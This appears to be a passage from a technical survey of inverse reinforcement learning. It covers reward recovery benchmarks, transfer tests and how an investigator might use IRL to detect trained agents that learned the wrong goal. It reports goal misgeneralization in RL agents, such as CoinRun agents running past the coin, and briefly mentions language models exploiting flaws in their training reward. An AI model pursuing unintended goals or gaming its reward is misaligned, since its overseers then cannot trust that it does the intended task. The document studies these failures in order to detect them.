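| Model | Average KL divergence from observed outcomes |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Separate value for each object and agent | 0.092 |

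The last row fits each agent's choices directly instead of predicting them from training, so it is the best that any Boltzmann model could do. Latent policy gradients cover 79% of the distance between equal probabilities and this limit. Ignoring the order of training makes the fit only slightly worse, so order explains little of the overall variation, although it has a strong effect in some cases.

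The model also worked on agents unlike those used to fit it. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it had a divergence of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. It could therefore supply a prior over goals before an investigator observes a new agent. So far the evidence comes from one algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

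### Inferring the reward while the agent learns

An investigator with access to training can use the changes in an agent's policy as well as its final behaviour. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assumed that each change is a soft policy improvement, as in the example with the door and levers. They proved that two consecutive policies, π₁ and π₂, then determine the reward up to potential shaping. One reward that explains the change is

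r(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ × expected KL divergence of π₁ from π₂ in the next state.

In the example, this formula gives −0.01 for the door, 0.43 for entering the room and almost 0 for the better lever. The lever route is therefore worth 0.44 more than the door, which is the correct difference. The investigator gets this answer from the random policy and the policy after one update, even though the updated agent still prefers the door.

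Jacq and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. With the exact policies before and after one update, the inferred reward led to an optimal policy with a score of 5.68, although the updated learner itself scored only 0.72. They then gave the observer 1,000 recorded moves per update and had it assume the wrong α, 0.7 instead of 0.3. Some learners also used other algorithms:

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Score from the inferred reward |
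|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method tolerated these mismatches fairly well, though the scores measure only how useful the inferred reward was for planning, not how close it was to the true reward. Policies trained on the inferred reward beat the learner's last observed policy in three of four simulated control tasks with PPO learners. In the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the trained policy did worse than the learner's starting policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

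*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) instead assumes that the learner changes its parameters in the direction that most increases its expected return, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For each feature, the investigator calculates how the parameters would change if that feature alone earned reward, then finds the weights whose combined effect best matches the actual change. This is an ordinary least-squares problem if the investigator has saved copies of the network and knows the learning rate. Otherwise, the investigator first estimates the policies from recorded behaviour. The estimated weights become unreliable as the learner approaches an optimum, because the updates shrink towards zero.

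In a grid world with five regions, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights for four kinds of learner, including Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of them and needed more updates for two others. Ramponi and colleagues also inferred a useful reward for a hopping robot. They gave their method a short list of reward features, such as distance moved, while the competing method had to learn its reward with a neural network, so the improvement may come partly from the smaller hypothesis space. A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), uses only trajectories but assumes a known, small learning rate and a specific gradient algorithm.

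How much an observer can infer about an agent's goals from watching it learn depends on what the observer can assume about the learning process. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first considered a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. They proved that an observer can learn which actions are best but cannot in general learn the size of the rewards. For example, a learner that quickly settles on a lever worth 1 may behave the same way whether the alternative is worth 0.9 or nothing. If the learner instead converges to a Boltzmann policy with known β, its remaining mistakes reveal how much the rewards differ. For that case, they proved that the average error in the inferred values shrinks over time.

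These methods try to infer the reward that drives the agent's updates. That is the training reward, which an investigator who trained the agent already has on record. If the cross was always in the top right corner during training, rewarding the cross and rewarding the corner would have produced the same updates, so the investigator could not tell from even a complete record of training which of the two the agent learned to pursue.

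## Benchmarks: recovering a known reward from agents trained on it

In most tests of IRL with neural networks, researchers train an agent on a known reward and record some of its episodes. An IRL algorithm, which isn't given the reward, fits a second network, the *reward network*, to the recordings, and the researchers score the result. In most of these experiments the trained agent stands in for a human demonstrator, because it is easy to record and its reward is known. The experiments still show how well IRL works on trained agents, provided that the agent did learn the reward it was trained on.

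### Adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator* estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert. The policy network receives reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If training succeeds, the policy behaves exactly like the expert, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair and contains no information about the expert's reward.

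Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward could be read from it. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), uses

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action and f is the function to be learned. When training has succeeded, D is ½ everywhere, so exp(f) must equal π. The policy by then matches the expert's policy π_E, which gives f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

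The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Its sum over an episode is the total of f plus an entropy bonus, which is the objective of the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1. For an expert that fits this model, log π_E(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), called the *advantage* of the action.

The advantage explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is just the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is set to zero everywhere, which can be done for any policy. Fu and colleagues call the advantage heavily *entangled* with the training environment, because its value for each action depends on what the best policy would do in that environment.

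### Separating the reward from the shaping

To disentangle the two, AIRL splits f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from a second function, h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term g depends only on the current state, so it cannot encode which action to take, and the potential h accounts for the rest. Fu and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a true reward that depends only on the state, and a condition on how the states connect.

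The last condition limits which other rewards could produce the same policy. Two rewards that give a maximum causal entropy agent the same policy differ by potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If both rewards depend only on s, this difference must be the same whichever action the agent takes, so every state one move away from s must have the same potential. Call two states *linked* if some state leads to both of them in one move. If chains of links connect all the states, Φ is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. The chessboard world fails this test because squares are linked only to squares of the same color.

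When transitions are random, only the average of Φ over the next states has to agree, so chains of links are no longer enough. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the requirement in terms of matrix rank. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that conditions that guarantee transfer when the expert's whole policy is known do not guarantee it when the investigator has only recordings. It proves that observing two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments is enough. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

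### Three measures of success

Benchmarks score a recovered reward in three ways:

- *Imitation return* is the true reward earned, in the original environment, by the policy that comes out of the algorithm.
- *Reward agreement* is the correlation or distance between the recovered reward and the true one, for example the EPIC distance.
- *Transfer return* is the true reward earned by a new agent trained on the recovered reward in a changed environment.

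A small example shows how far they can come apart. A world has two states, X and Y, and two buttons, "stay" and "switch". Every step that begins in Y earns 10, whichever button the agent presses, and steps that begin in X earn nothing. The discount is 0.9. A maximum causal entropy expert with α = 1 goes to Y and stays there, choosing the better button 99.99% of the time. If AIRL's f may depend on the state and the button, it recovers the advantage:

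| State and button | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0 | −9 |
| X, switch | 0 | 0 |
| Y, stay | 10 | 0 |
| Y, switch | 10 | −9 |

The imitation return is perfect, because an agent trained on the recovered reward presses the same buttons as the expert. But the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. The EPIC distance, computed over all combinations of state, button and next state, is 0.71, which is the value for unrelated rewards.

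Suppose an engineer swaps the wiring of the buttons. The recovered reward is still highest for pressing "switch" in X, but that now leaves the agent in X. A new agent trained on the recovered reward therefore earns almost no true reward, while one trained on the true reward would earn 10 a step. The split version of AIRL avoids this. It can explain the expert with g equal to 0 in X and 10 in Y, and h equal to about 90 in X and 100 in Y. An agent trained on that g reaches Y under either wiring.

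Trained networks show the same pattern. When Gleave and colleagues scored AIRL rewards with EPIC, the rewards were far from the true reward, although the policies learned alongside them did well.

### The first tests on simulated robots and games

Fu and colleagues first tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in random environments with 16 states, where only state 0 had a reward. AIRL recovered this reward when the reward it learned could depend only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage function instead, and an agent trained on that function in an environment with different transitions did only slightly better than random.

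They then used experts trained by reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies. In one task, a point must get round a wall to reach a goal, and its gap moves to the other side of the maze for the transfer test. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led new agents to the goal. The other rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In another task the expert was a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. For the transfer test, the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, for a return of 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59 on the injured one. On the standard ant benchmark, without injury, GAIL had the best imitation return of the methods tested, 1,359 against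 the expert's 1,538, while state-only AIRL scored 1,089. On a running "half-cheetah", state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for AIRL without the state-only restriction, so the restriction that made rewards transferable also made imitation worse.

Video games were harder for AIRL. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, applied it to eight recorded episodes from experts trained with PPO. An Atari game gives the networks 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid. On Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks, the best versions of AIRL came close to the expert. On the racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points and plain AIRL scored none, the same as a random player. Improved versions scored some points with policies that had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid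 other cars.

Tucker and colleagues tested the discriminator on new episodes from the same expert. By the end of successful training, it should mistake half of the expert's moves for the imitator's. It mistook more than half, which means that part of the problem was that it had memorised the recordings it was trained on. Training it on more of the imitator's past behaviour reduced the memorisation.

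The only score in this study was the imitation return. A low return does not show that the inferred reward is wrong, because the policy may have failed to learn from a good reward. On Enduro, the policy did not avoid other cars, which could be due to either a wrong reward or a failure to learn.

### Short episodes and unseen branches

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses tiny tasks instead of realistic ones. Each task tests for one possible fault, with an expert that is either computed exactly or scripted.

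Two of the tasks test whether episode length distorts the result. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave early. In one version every step earns +1, so it should stay, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should leave. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the reverse.

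GAIL can achieve a good imitation return even when the reward it recovers contains no information about the expert. It can reward its policy with −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from the expert. If the policy gets no reward after an episode ends, the positive version favours long episodes and the negative version favours short ones, even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Many robot benchmarks end the episode when the robot falls over, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot to stay upright.

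AIRL's leftover constant can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets 1 for leaving through an exit and nothing for other moves, and the recovered reward is correct except that it is 0.2 too high everywhere. Next to the exit, leaving is worth 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so a new agent trained on this reward never leaves.

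A common remedy is to make every episode the same length. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) did this because GAIL and AIRL need recordings of fixed length. This creates a problem for an audit, because an agent whose training episodes always ended at the goal has never learned what to do after reaching it. Its moves after that point would be recorded as if they expressed its goal.

Another DERAIL task tests methods on a part of the environment that the recordings never show. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and goes right twice, to a leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the left branch, which the expert never visits, and can go left to a leaf worth 1 or right to a leaf worth −1. Methods that learned a reward for states and actions did worse than random choice because they had learned from the expert's moves that going right is good. Methods with state-only rewards did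 about as well as random choice.

An investigator with a simulator can start the expert on the left branch and watch what it does, but its choice there may be arbitrary if it never visited that branch in training.

Freire and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm. In a task where the agent traces a curve, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random. A single failure to recover the reward is therefore weak evidence about IRL in general or about the agent.

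### What learned reward networks respond to

A reward network may predict the true reward accurately and still have learned something else. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks directly on the true reward of each step in recordings of an expert, instead of inferring the reward from behaviour. This should be easier than IRL, so IRL could be expected to share the faults they found.

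In a grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a green block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Michaud and colleagues computed how much each pixel affected the reward network's output and found that the picture from before the move had little effect, although it showed where the block was. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so they guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 1 when no green block was visible and 0 otherwise.

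They checked this with pictures that never occur in the game. When they erased the block, the network output a reward close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks on the grid, it output about 0 when the agent reached one of them. With many blocks, its output was negative.

Yet when Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in a grid with two blocks, those trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. With two blocks, the network's rewards changed to about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a block was still the best thing to do. They point out that an object that deleted all the green blocks would make this reward fail completely, since an agent trained on it would head for that object.

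They also examined reward networks for two Atari games by blurring parts of the screen. In Breakout, the network responded mainly to the ball. In Seaquest, it responded mainly to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful. When they hid the score in Seaquest, the network's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on it still learned to score:

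| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

These methods show which parts of the image affect the output, but not which of those effects would change an agent's behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, is a large change to the output that leaves behaviour the same. The methods are most useful for suggesting what to alter in a transfer test.

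A reward that people can read would make this kind of inspection easier. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as program code from recordings of the expert, using about 2,000 model calls per task. Across four simulated bodies and two language models, new agents trained on this code achieved between 77% and 98% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. An auditor can check the code for a line that reads the score display, though code can also reward the wrong thing in ways that are hard to spot. The new agents were tested only in the unchanged environment, so these results don't show whether the reward would work in a different one.

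### Where recovery stands in 2025 and 2026

Imitation is now close to solved on the standard robot benchmarks. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) limits how far the reward can move in each update, which in theory ensures that no update makes the expert's behaviour less likely. Its imitating policy matched or beat the expert on four of five simulated bodies, including the ant, where it scored 5,967 against the expert's 5,926. It fell short on harder tasks, scoring 8.8 against 11.5 in a large maze and 254 against 1,063 with a robot hand that turns a pen.

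Results for older methods vary widely between studies. In that study, AIRL earned 281 with a simulated humanoid whose expert earned 5,501. In *GRACE*, AIRL with 200 recorded episodes earned 6,512 with a humanoid, slightly more than an agent trained on the true reward. The two studies use different experts and set-ups, so the gap cannot be attributed to a single cause, but it is much larger than most of the differences between methods that either study reports.

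Estimated rewards often agree closely with the true ones on the kind of behaviour the algorithm has seen. *SynIL* (2026) compared the two on nine standard sets of recordings of simulated robots and found correlations from 0.53 to 0.996, with seven above 0.8. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also infers how much the reward varies, reports a correlation of 0.92 between its estimated average return and the true one. *SynIL*'s correlations are for rewards summed over 200 steps. These totals can be accurate even when the rewards for individual steps are wrong, because the errors may cancel.

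A stricter test asks about states that the agent did not visit. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents with PPO in the same environment on different rewards. In FourRooms, eight agents collected coloured objects, each with its own preferences among four colours. In Highway, five agents drove with different weights on speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes. A third environment simulated people who choose among recommended items and tire of topics. Its eight "experts" were exact planners, not trained networks. For each agent, the researchers measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in states that only the other agents had visited:

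| Environment | Each agent separately, 100 decisions | Shared patterns, 100 decisions | Each agent separately, 10,000 decisions | Shared patterns, 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| FourRooms | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

When the reward in Highway was inferred from little data and one agent at a time, it tended to correlate negatively with the true reward in unvisited states. The new method does better by assuming that all the agents' action preferences are weighted mixtures of a few shared patterns, four in these tests. It estimates an agent's weights from its behaviour in the states it visited, and uses the other agents' behaviour to learn the patterns in the states it didn't. Assuming that all the agents had the same reward did not work, giving a correlation of at most 0.15.

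A correlation of 0.72 means the recovered reward accounts for about half the variation in the true one. The comparison also leaves out one difficulty, the ambiguity from shaping, because Tran and colleagues assume that the true reward has a particular form and convert the true rewards to that form before comparing.

This suggests a practical method for an investigator with access to training. The investigator could train a family of agents on other rewards in the same environment, then use the patterns those agents share to fill in what the recordings of the agent under study do not show. The method cannot detect unusual behavior that appears only in states the agent under study has not yet visited.

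### Transfer in current tests

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommendation environment, where they could compute the best possible result exactly. They made each simulated person's favourite topic rarer, which pushed the new policies into states that the original behaviour had seldom reached. IQ-Learn, one of the methods they compared, learns action values from the recordings and derives a reward from them. Its policies were competitive when the environment was unchanged. But for every additional 10 percentage points of time that a policy spent in unvisited states, its return fell by 17 percentage points, measured as a share of the best possible return. With shared patterns, return did not clearly decline.

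IQ-Learn is therefore a modern example of a method that imitates agents well but recovers their rewards poorly. Its reward agreement in unvisited states was also low in this environment, at 0.13 with 500 decisions per agent.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the remedy that theory recommends, which is to observe the expert in several environments. The experts were exact maximum causal entropy agents in worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method saw 100 episodes. The researchers then computed a policy for each of 1,000 new sets of transitions and recorded the largest loss of return. The training environments were either all about equally different from each other or differed unevenly:

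| What the method learned | Worst loss, evenly different | Worst loss, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the policy, from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GAIL's reward, from one environment | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| An IRL reward, from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| An IRL reward, from ten environments in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| An IRL reward, from environments chosen for information | 0.03 | 0.13 |

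A reward inferred from a single environment transferred slightly worse than a copy of the expert's policy. Inferring a reward had an advantage only when the expert had acted in several environments. The methods performed about equally well in the training environments when those environments all revealed the same information about the reward.

Choosing informative mazes also saved data. In a set of 100 random mazes, this method did as well with 20 episodes as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that it values all the cells it can reach equally. A trained network might behave differently there, either because it never saw such a maze in training or because it keeps trying to reach a goal that is cut off.

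Neither of these transfer tests used trained networks as experts. Tran and colleagues left out FourRooms and Highway because ordinary changes to those environments did not lead agents into sufficiently unfamiliar states, and because a failure there could have come from training the new agent. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains new policies on its recovered rewards in mazes and a simulated kitchen, but for two harder tasks it only checks whether the reward distinguishes good episodes from bad ones, which a reward can do while still ranking individual moves wrongly.

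### When the expert did not learn the whole reward

All these scores take the training reward as the right answer, so an IRL method scores lower if it misses a part of the reward that the expert failed to learn. This could happen in one of the DERAIL tasks, where the agent has to make ten correct two-way choices in a row and earns nothing until the end. An agent that explores at random reaches the reward on average once in 1,024 episodes. If training stopped before the agent had learned from such a success, its behaviour would give no evidence of the reward, and a method that reported no goal would be right about the agent but score badly. Freire and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the algorithms an optimal expert.

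In practice, trained agents sometimes fall short of the best possible score. On a number-sorting task in DERAIL, PPO trained on the true reward missed the best score in some runs. In Michaud and colleagues' table, one agent trained on Seaquest's true reward earned 1,746 with the score visible, and another earned 934 with it hidden. Both had the same reward, so at least the weaker agent left many available points uncollected. Recordings of that agent might lack whole strategies, such as a way of reaching some of the targets.

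The same doubt applies to the correlations in Highway and FourRooms. An agent trained with a small penalty for changing lanes may have learned to ignore it. The recovered reward should then omit the penalty, which would lower its correlation with the training reward. The experts in the recommendation environment were exact planners, so this problem does not arise there, but recovery was still far from perfect. Some of the error must therefore come from the method or the limited recordings.

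Before running IRL, an investigator can test whether each part of the reward affected the agent by changing one part of the situation at a time. If the driving agent changes lanes just as often when it gains nothing by doing so, the lane-change penalty probably had no effect on it, and the investigator should not expect any method to recover that penalty.

The transfer tests above compare a new agent, trained on the recovered reward, with an agent that has the true reward. To find out what a particular network pursues, an investigator could instead run the original network in the changed environment and check whether an agent trained on the recovered reward does the same thing. This test would not rely on the training reward. If the original ant, with two legs disabled, kept trying to run sideways, a recovered reward that makes a new ant crawl forwards would describe the task well but predict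 that network's behaviour poorly.

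## Agents known to have learned the wrong goal

An algorithm that always returned the training reward would score well on most benchmarks but would never reveal that an agent had learned a different goal. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained are a better test of whether an algorithm can detect this, because their behaviour in altered levels shows that the training reward describes them badly.

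The games come from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Each agent was a network that saw only the current screen. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million steps, normally on 100,000 levels, and then tested it without further training on levels with one thing changed:

| Game | Source of reward | Pattern in the training levels | Change in the test | What the agent did |
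|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| Maze, first version | Reaching some cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | One object, both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
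| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by luck. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than luck alone would explain, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

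Agents can learn the wrong goal even from a pattern that doesn't always hold in training. In the first maze game, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region in the top right corner. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In the second maze game, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials. This figure excludes mazes where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

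Keys and chests differs from the other games because the agent must collect keys to get the reward. Keys are scarce in training, so the agent needs all of them to open as many chests as possible. Half the keys are useless in the test, and fetching them only delays the reward. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

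### The policy and the critic disagree

In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" both explain why the agent runs to the end of the level. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "move right".

PPO trains two outputs together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and PPO uses this estimate to improve the actor. After training, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

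Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through it. An agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but the actor kept going.

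The critic may prefer the wall because it learned to predict reward, and the reward was always beside that wall in training. An investigator can use a critic to think of possible goals, but treating its output as the agent's goal would give the wrong answer here. IRL infers values from the actor's moves, so for this agent the inferred values should differ from the critic's.

### How IRL would diagnose the wrong goal

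Langosco and colleagues did not compute a posterior over goals for their trained networks. Doing so would take four steps:

1. List the training reward and the other goals that would have earned it in training.
2. Compute the posterior over these goals from the agent's moves in training levels.
3. Compute it again from levels where the goals call for different moves.
4. Check separately that the agent is still competent in the new levels.

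For CoinRun, the list would include reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right. The prior could favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that occur more often in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short online essay, suggests a reason to favour simple goals. A simple goal should fix fewer of the network's weights, so training could reach it through more combinations of weights. The essay proposes experiments to test this idea but reports none.

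The seven-cell corridor can serve as a small version of CoinRun. The agent starts in cell 4 and always walks to the right-hand end, cell 7. The candidate goals are the coin and the right-hand end, with equal priors. The investigator assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 and a discount of 0.9. Recording stops when the agent reaches either goal. Neither goal blocks the way to the other.

| Position of the coin | What the agent reaches first | Probability that its goal is the coin |
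|---|---|---|
| Cell 7, as in training | Both together | 0.50 |
| Cell 6 | The coin | 0.51 |
| Cell 1 | The right-hand end | 0.01 |

With the coin in cell 7, the posterior stays at 0.50 however many runs are observed, because the two goals give every action the same value. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's concept of experimental unidentifiability. Runs on the training levels can still rule out other goals, such as avoiding the coin, and can show whether the agent plans reasonably well.

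Nearly all the information comes from the third row. A single run in which the agent moves away from the coin favours the right-hand end as its goal by 77 to 1, because an agent whose goal was the coin would have had to make three mistakes in a row.

The slight preference for the coin in the second row could mislead an investigator who collected a lot of data. After 100 such levels, the odds would favour the coin by about 245 to 1, even though the agent is heading for the end. The coin is closer than the end, and at a fixed β the model predicts fewer mistakes close to a goal. This agent makes no mistakes, so its behaviour fits the closer goal slightly better on each level. Fitting β to the agent's behaviour would remove nearly all of this error. It is safer still to use levels where the candidate goals require different moves.

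How informative a changed level is also depends on the discount. Suppose the agent in keys and chests has a key and is next to the last chest, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another key, now useless, would take ten extra moves to fetch. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.999, so for an agent that cares only about chests, the delay lowers the chest's value by 0.01. Under the assumed model with β = 10, such an agent would fetch the key 48% of the time. An agent that valued keys as much as chests would almost always fetch it. Observing one detour therefore only doubles the odds that the agent values keys, even though the detour can look obviously misguided to a person. With a discount of 0.9, the same detour would multiply those odds by more than 200.

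### Why competence needs a separate check

The fourth step is necessary because the probabilities of the candidate goals always add up to one, even if the agent can no longer act competently. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues classified runs where the agent died or got stuck as failures of capability.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that it would succeed with a little extra training or a suitable prompt. The paper calls this definition of capability provisional.

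An example from Shah and colleagues shows the difference between a wrong goal and a lost ability. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. In training, a partner bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

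Bayesian inference over "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" would assign probabilities to both goals in both tests, but the agent has a goal only in the first. An investigator could check for a goal by comparing the agent with one that moves at random, or by testing whether either goal predicts its moves well.

The investigator also has to decide how low the agent's reward must be to count as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but do not define "low reward". In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in many levels, so whether it counts as failing can depend on the threshold.

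### What researchers have done with trained networks

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposed training agents in environments where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing them where those objectives differ. A separate proposal was to run IRL on a language model's behaviour in a task and inspect the resulting objective.

Researchers have since carried out the first proposal many times. But a search of papers and online essays up to December 2026 found no study that runs IRL on trained agents known to have misgeneralized. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) is about preventing the failure, and reports that grid-world agents are less likely to misgeneralize when the training method selects levels by regret than when it generates them at random. *IR³*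 (2026) uses IRL, but on language models that exploit flaws in their training reward.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) comes close to the third step. It infers whether a CoinRun agent intended to get the coin from whether the agent adapts when the coin is moved. This requires that the observer and the agent share a causal model of the game, and that the observer can make enough changes to the game. The method gives a yes-or-no answer about intention rather than a posterior over rewards.

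Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a proprietary algorithm called ACE to generate the list of possible rewards in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no information about reward. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

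The researchers used the two functions in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For another agent, a person looked at an image typical of each function and chose the one that showed the intended goal. This agent then trained on the chosen function for 100,000 steps. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right:

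| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

ACE inferred the rewards from images and past rewards without using the standard agent's moves, so this is not IRL. Its two functions are hypotheses about what the designer intended, but since both were compatible with training, they are also hypotheses about what the agent might have learned. An investigator could use a method like this for the first step instead of writing a list by hand.

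Some cases in Shah and colleagues' study involve more than two possible goals. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so shields are useful throughout. When an agent trained on these episodes was tested for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

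The training episodes were consistent with a range of goals, from wanting shields only while there are monsters to always preferring shields to apples. Shah and colleagues placed the agent's goal between these extremes by comparing its average apple and shield counts with those of agents trained on longer episodes. The agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as the one trained on 200-step episodes.

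Their Tree Gridworld is harder to interpret. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously and never starts over. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal before this change as chopping trees as fast as possible. But an agent that wanted as much wood as possible over the long run, and had not yet learned how regrowth works, could have behaved the same way. An investigator who used IRL and computed the best moves from the simulator's true rules would mistake this ignorance for a preference for quick wood.

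### When counting is enough

For the second maze game, an investigator could count how often the agent reaches each object first, as Langosco and colleagues did. Counting takes little effort and requires neither a planner nor a rationality model. If an agent with two objects in easy reach nearly always goes to the same one, a posterior over its goals would add little.

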